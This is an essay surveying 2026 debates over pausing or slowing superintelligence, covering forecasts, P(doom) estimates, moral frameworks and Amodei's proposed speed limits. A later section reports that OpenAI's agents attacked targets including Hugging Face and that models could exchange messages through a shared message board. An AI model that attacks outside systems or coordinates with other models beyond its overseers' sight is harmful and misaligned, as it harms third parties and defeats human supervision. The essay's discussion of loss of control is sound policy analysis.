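Suppose Ines thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research lowers this risk by only 1% a year. She counts only people alive today and uses Bostrom's rule, under which she should launch at any risk below 69%, so she wants superintelligence now. Karim puts the risk at 5% and thinks research lowers it by 10% a year. He counts future generations and uses Binder's rule with a background risk of 0.1% a year, so he should wait about 15 years, until the risk from superintelligence falls to about 1%.

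If Karim and Ines swapped moral views but kept their beliefs about AI, they would also swap sides. Karim would want to launch immediately, because his 5% is far below the 19% maximum under Bostrom's rule. Ines would want to wait nearly 190 years. She could also come to favour delay without changing her moral view. If she decided that safety research lowers the danger by 10% a year, she would want to wait about 11 years, even if her P(doom) for a launch today stayed at 60%.

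## Positions on slowing or speeding up AI, and the beliefs behind them

In November 2026, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei both thought that superintelligence could be only a few years away and could go terribly wrong. Christiano wanted AI companies to pause part of their research. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a slowdown instead. Ines and Karim disagreed because they had different moral views and different beliefs about safety research. Real people also disagree about what rivals would do and how a pause would end.

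### Those who want a pause or a ban

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its forecasters became more alarmed that autumn. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

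Some predictions of AI catastrophe depend on whether AI companies slow down. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years *unless* AI companies slow down substantially.

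The project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants governments to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they can without losing.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They think this outcome is much easier to predict than its date. They want an international ban, with controls on even quite small collections of advanced chips. A later date would give governments more time to agree on a ban, but it would not weaken their case for one.

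Other people make similar demands with lower estimates of the risk. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's overall estimate as a 50% chance of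 disaster if development continues at full speed.

### Those who expect slower change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to take about as long to adopt AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

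This slowness is also their main reason for expecting a low risk of catastrophe. An AI system would normally have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would have many chances to notice problems. They give no P(doom) because they think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They want governments to build resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, through measures such as better cyber defences. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those developers failed.

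AI's rapid progress in mathematics in 2026 doesn't refute a theory about adoption, but the theory is less reassuring if AI can become dangerous before most people have adopted it. Scott Alexander thinks this is likely. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI. He expects AI to take about ten years after AGI to do even half of knowledge work. For comparison, personal computers took about 20 years to spread through workplaces. If he is right, AI companies will be running the first superhuman systems while many businesses are still learning to use earlier ones.

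Ege Erdil also expects automation to take longer, but he has worked to speed it up. In 2025 he, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose stated aim was to automate all work. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argued that people discover technologies once the earlier ones they depend on exist, and that societies have little power to refuse them. On this view, if one country holds back, others will automate anyway. Barnett has also argued that if AI is delayed, people will die whom faster medical progress would have saved.

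Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, told Patel that he expects full automation in about 2040. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Both agreed that the world needs a serious plan at either probability, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

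Some people who expect AGI later are still pessimistic about it. Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to arrive later than many people expect AGI, but he thinks it is more likely than not to end in disaster. A pause in large training runs would do little to reduce this danger, because such an AI would not need a large data centre.

### Building what one fears

Amodei has said several times that powerful AI will arrive soon. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, he says the world is a few years from "a country of geniuses in a data center". In a January 2026 essay, discussed in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, he suggested that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without help. In September 2025 he told an Axios conference that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without specifying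 an outcome or a time frame.

Amodei builds AI anyway, partly because of its expected benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also believes a careful company can make the whole industry safer. Anthropic asks people it hires to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also makes the whole field move faster. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

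Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough, persuading rivals to copy them may not make up for the extra speed. Other company leaders hold similar combinations of views. Elon Musk, whose company also builds AI, joined Altman in welcoming Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

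The table gives each position in its most recent form.

| Who | Timing | Danger | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated AI research probably in 2027 | Probable loss of control without a slowdown | Pause, then an international deal |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No firm date | Near-certain extinction if anyone builds it | International ban |
| Christiano, 2026 | 1 in 3 chance of AI that could topple a government within a year | 50% at full speed | Pause on better algorithms until security and alignment improve |
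| Amodei, 2026 | A few years | Serious, but "very small" with the right choices | Legal limits on speed, no pause |
| Alexander, 2026 | AGI by 2034 | 20% | US–China slowdown |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation in about 2040 | Does not expect AI to kill everyone in the next few years | No pause yet |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Decades of gradual adoption | Low, with no number | Resilience |
| Byrnes, 2025 | 5 to 25 years | Above 50% | More time for alignment research |

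People who expect AGI sooner call for slower progress more often, but their timelines alone don't predict their positions. For example, Byrnes and Erdil disagree about slowing AI even though Byrnes's range of AGI dates includes Erdil's, and Amodei expects powerful AI about as soon as people who want a pause do.

### When the dates move

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts because METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that AI itself was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. In August he had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

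Several methods support the new dates. Lifland and colleagues report that extending the recent rate of progress linearly gives the second half of 2027, even if AI speeds up research no further. Extrapolating the productivity gains that AI companies' staff attribute to AI gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 using only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure. However, most of these methods rely on the same few reports by AI companies and METR, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

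The group's preferred policy hardly changed. In July it had already proposed a delay to 2040, and in November it called a pause or substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent". The earlier date strengthened two of its reasons: companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and China could probably steal the method for training one if an American company built one soon.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people who changed their views so much because of METR's report should have believed what the companies were already saying. But he has seen no plan that would probably make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027, so he too wants more time. He adds that a plan should still work if the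 decisive events come later. The difference between his forecast and the AI Futures Project's has little effect on what he wants governments to do.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains that AI's success in mathematics persuaded him. Critics say that AI solves well-defined problems but can't ask deep new questions. Patel answers that AI companies mostly need solutions to well-defined problems, such as whether a change makes training more efficient, which they can usually test.

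All of this concerns how fast AI will improve, and gives no direct reason to change one's mind about whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone. Patel also still holds his earlier view of AI's weaknesses. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he writes that present models still can't automate office work because they lack basic abilities to learn. But he has changed his mind about how much that weakness will slow AI research.

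Amodei's call for a slowdown was a bigger change of policy. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls it "a real reversal" for someone who had thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. Faster recursive self-improvement and the attack by OpenAI's agents had both persuaded him, so we can't tell whether his timeline or his evidence about AI's behaviour mattered more.

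The economics writer Noah Smith is increasingly sceptical that discussions of AI safety should focus on whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. In Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he writes that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about these two questions.

### What employees and companies have done

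On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, which someone can want without thinking it is time to use it. OpenAI's response, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepted that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

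The attack by OpenAI's agents on targets including the AI company Hugging Face soon made the question more pressing. The investigation revealed that, for months, OpenAI had trained models that could exchange messages through what amounted to a shared message board. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details. Those details were evidence about how well companies supervise their models, so they could raise people's estimates of the danger without changing their timelines.

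#### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for the most advanced AI based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its staff. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but as Amodei wrote in September, it still chooses what to leave out.

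The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

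Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much each measure would slow AI down:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

They estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped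 that pacing could add "an extra year or two", but his 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months.

The figure of two or three days leaves out some of what the training delay could achieve. The delay's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of security work could be valuable even if AI elsewhere advances on schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

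Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. He thinks the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the other side. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that he called it "regulatory capture", which means a company shaping regulation to serve its own interests. Anthropic does have a lot to gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. Amodei published his November essay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was already winning the AI race when Amodei called for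 a slowdown in September. Karpf favours regulation but doesn't want the industry to write or enforce it.

Some details of the plan count against the charge. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for a single national standard and immunity for anyone who met it. Auditing requirements could still favour large companies, whatever Amodei intends. But even if his motives were entirely commercial, slower progress could still be safer. Häggström, Lifland and Mowshowitz, who have no such stake in Anthropic's success, want stronger measures than he does.

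### What a delay would buy

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, while Amodei seems to think that good choices within the United States and its allies could be enough. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States can slow down alone and stay ahead if making AI safe takes less time than that, but it would need an agreement with China if the work takes ten years.

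Alexander is less confident that a long delay would help. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI passes the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger altogether, this would bring his P(doom) down from 20% to 12%. He leaves it at roughly 20%, because he thinks most of the effect would be to postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, and P(doom) gives no credit for postponement. (Someone who cares about the people who would live during those centuries might give it a lot of credit.)

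He also guesses that a 30-year pause would carry a 5% chance of humanity destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline, for a combined risk of about 14%. If the danger from AI starts at 20%, a 30-year pause would improve humanity's chance of survival only if it cut that danger below about 7%. At the same yearly rate of background risk, a five-year pause would need to cut it only below about 18%. This helps explain why Astral Codex Ten describes pauses of around five years as "no-brainers" but is much less sure about 30 years.

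### Whether rivals would stop

People who expect rivals to keep going often conclude that a company or country gains nothing by stopping. In November 2026 Alexander argued against pauses by one company acting alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that such a pause can be conditional. A leading company could announce that it had stopped capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. It would then lose some of its lead but could keep competing. Companies could instead promise to pause if others do, but Irving doubts that this is any easier, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

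An agreement between governments would reduce the risk that a company gives up its lead for nothing, but somebody would have to enforce it. In Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause in training the most advanced models. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak answers that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The amount of surveillance needed depends on what kind of AI is dangerous. Inspectors could find a data centre that uses as much power as a city far more easily than Byrnes's gaming computer. Alexander thinks negotiations with China would have a 15% chance of producing a good pause if the United States sincerely sought one today.

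Fear of China can also be a reason to slow down. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both think China could steal an American superintelligence, or the method for making one. An American company that races ahead may therefore speed up China too, and the United States would then lose the lead it could have used to slow down later.

### Benefits, and who receives them

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a temporary pause in AI development could become permanent, and accepts a moderate risk of extinction because never building superintelligence would be worse. The post attributes recent progress largely to a surge of investment, which a pause could end. Investors would lose confidence, AI research would lose its funding, and further progress would come only from slow improvements in chips.

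Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, finds this fear hard to understand, because people are unlikely to forget about AI forever if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She compares the argument to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026).

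Grace's comparison works best for someone who gives great weight to future generations, who could still benefit if development restarted in 50 years, when many people alive today would be dead. Barnett's argument about lives lost to delay concerns people alive today, as does Bostrom's more recent work, where he sets aside his earlier emphasis on the far future. Grace and Barnett could agree about the chance of extinction and the length of a pause, and still disagree about whether the pause was worthwhile.

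The interests of AIs may also count. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed whether to regard superintelligent AIs as humanity's descendants or as invaders, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Parents don't usually think it a catastrophe that their children will one day run the world. Someone who sees AIs as descendants may therefore have a low P(doom) even if they expect machines to hold nearly all the power, while someone who sees them as invaders would count that future as doom.
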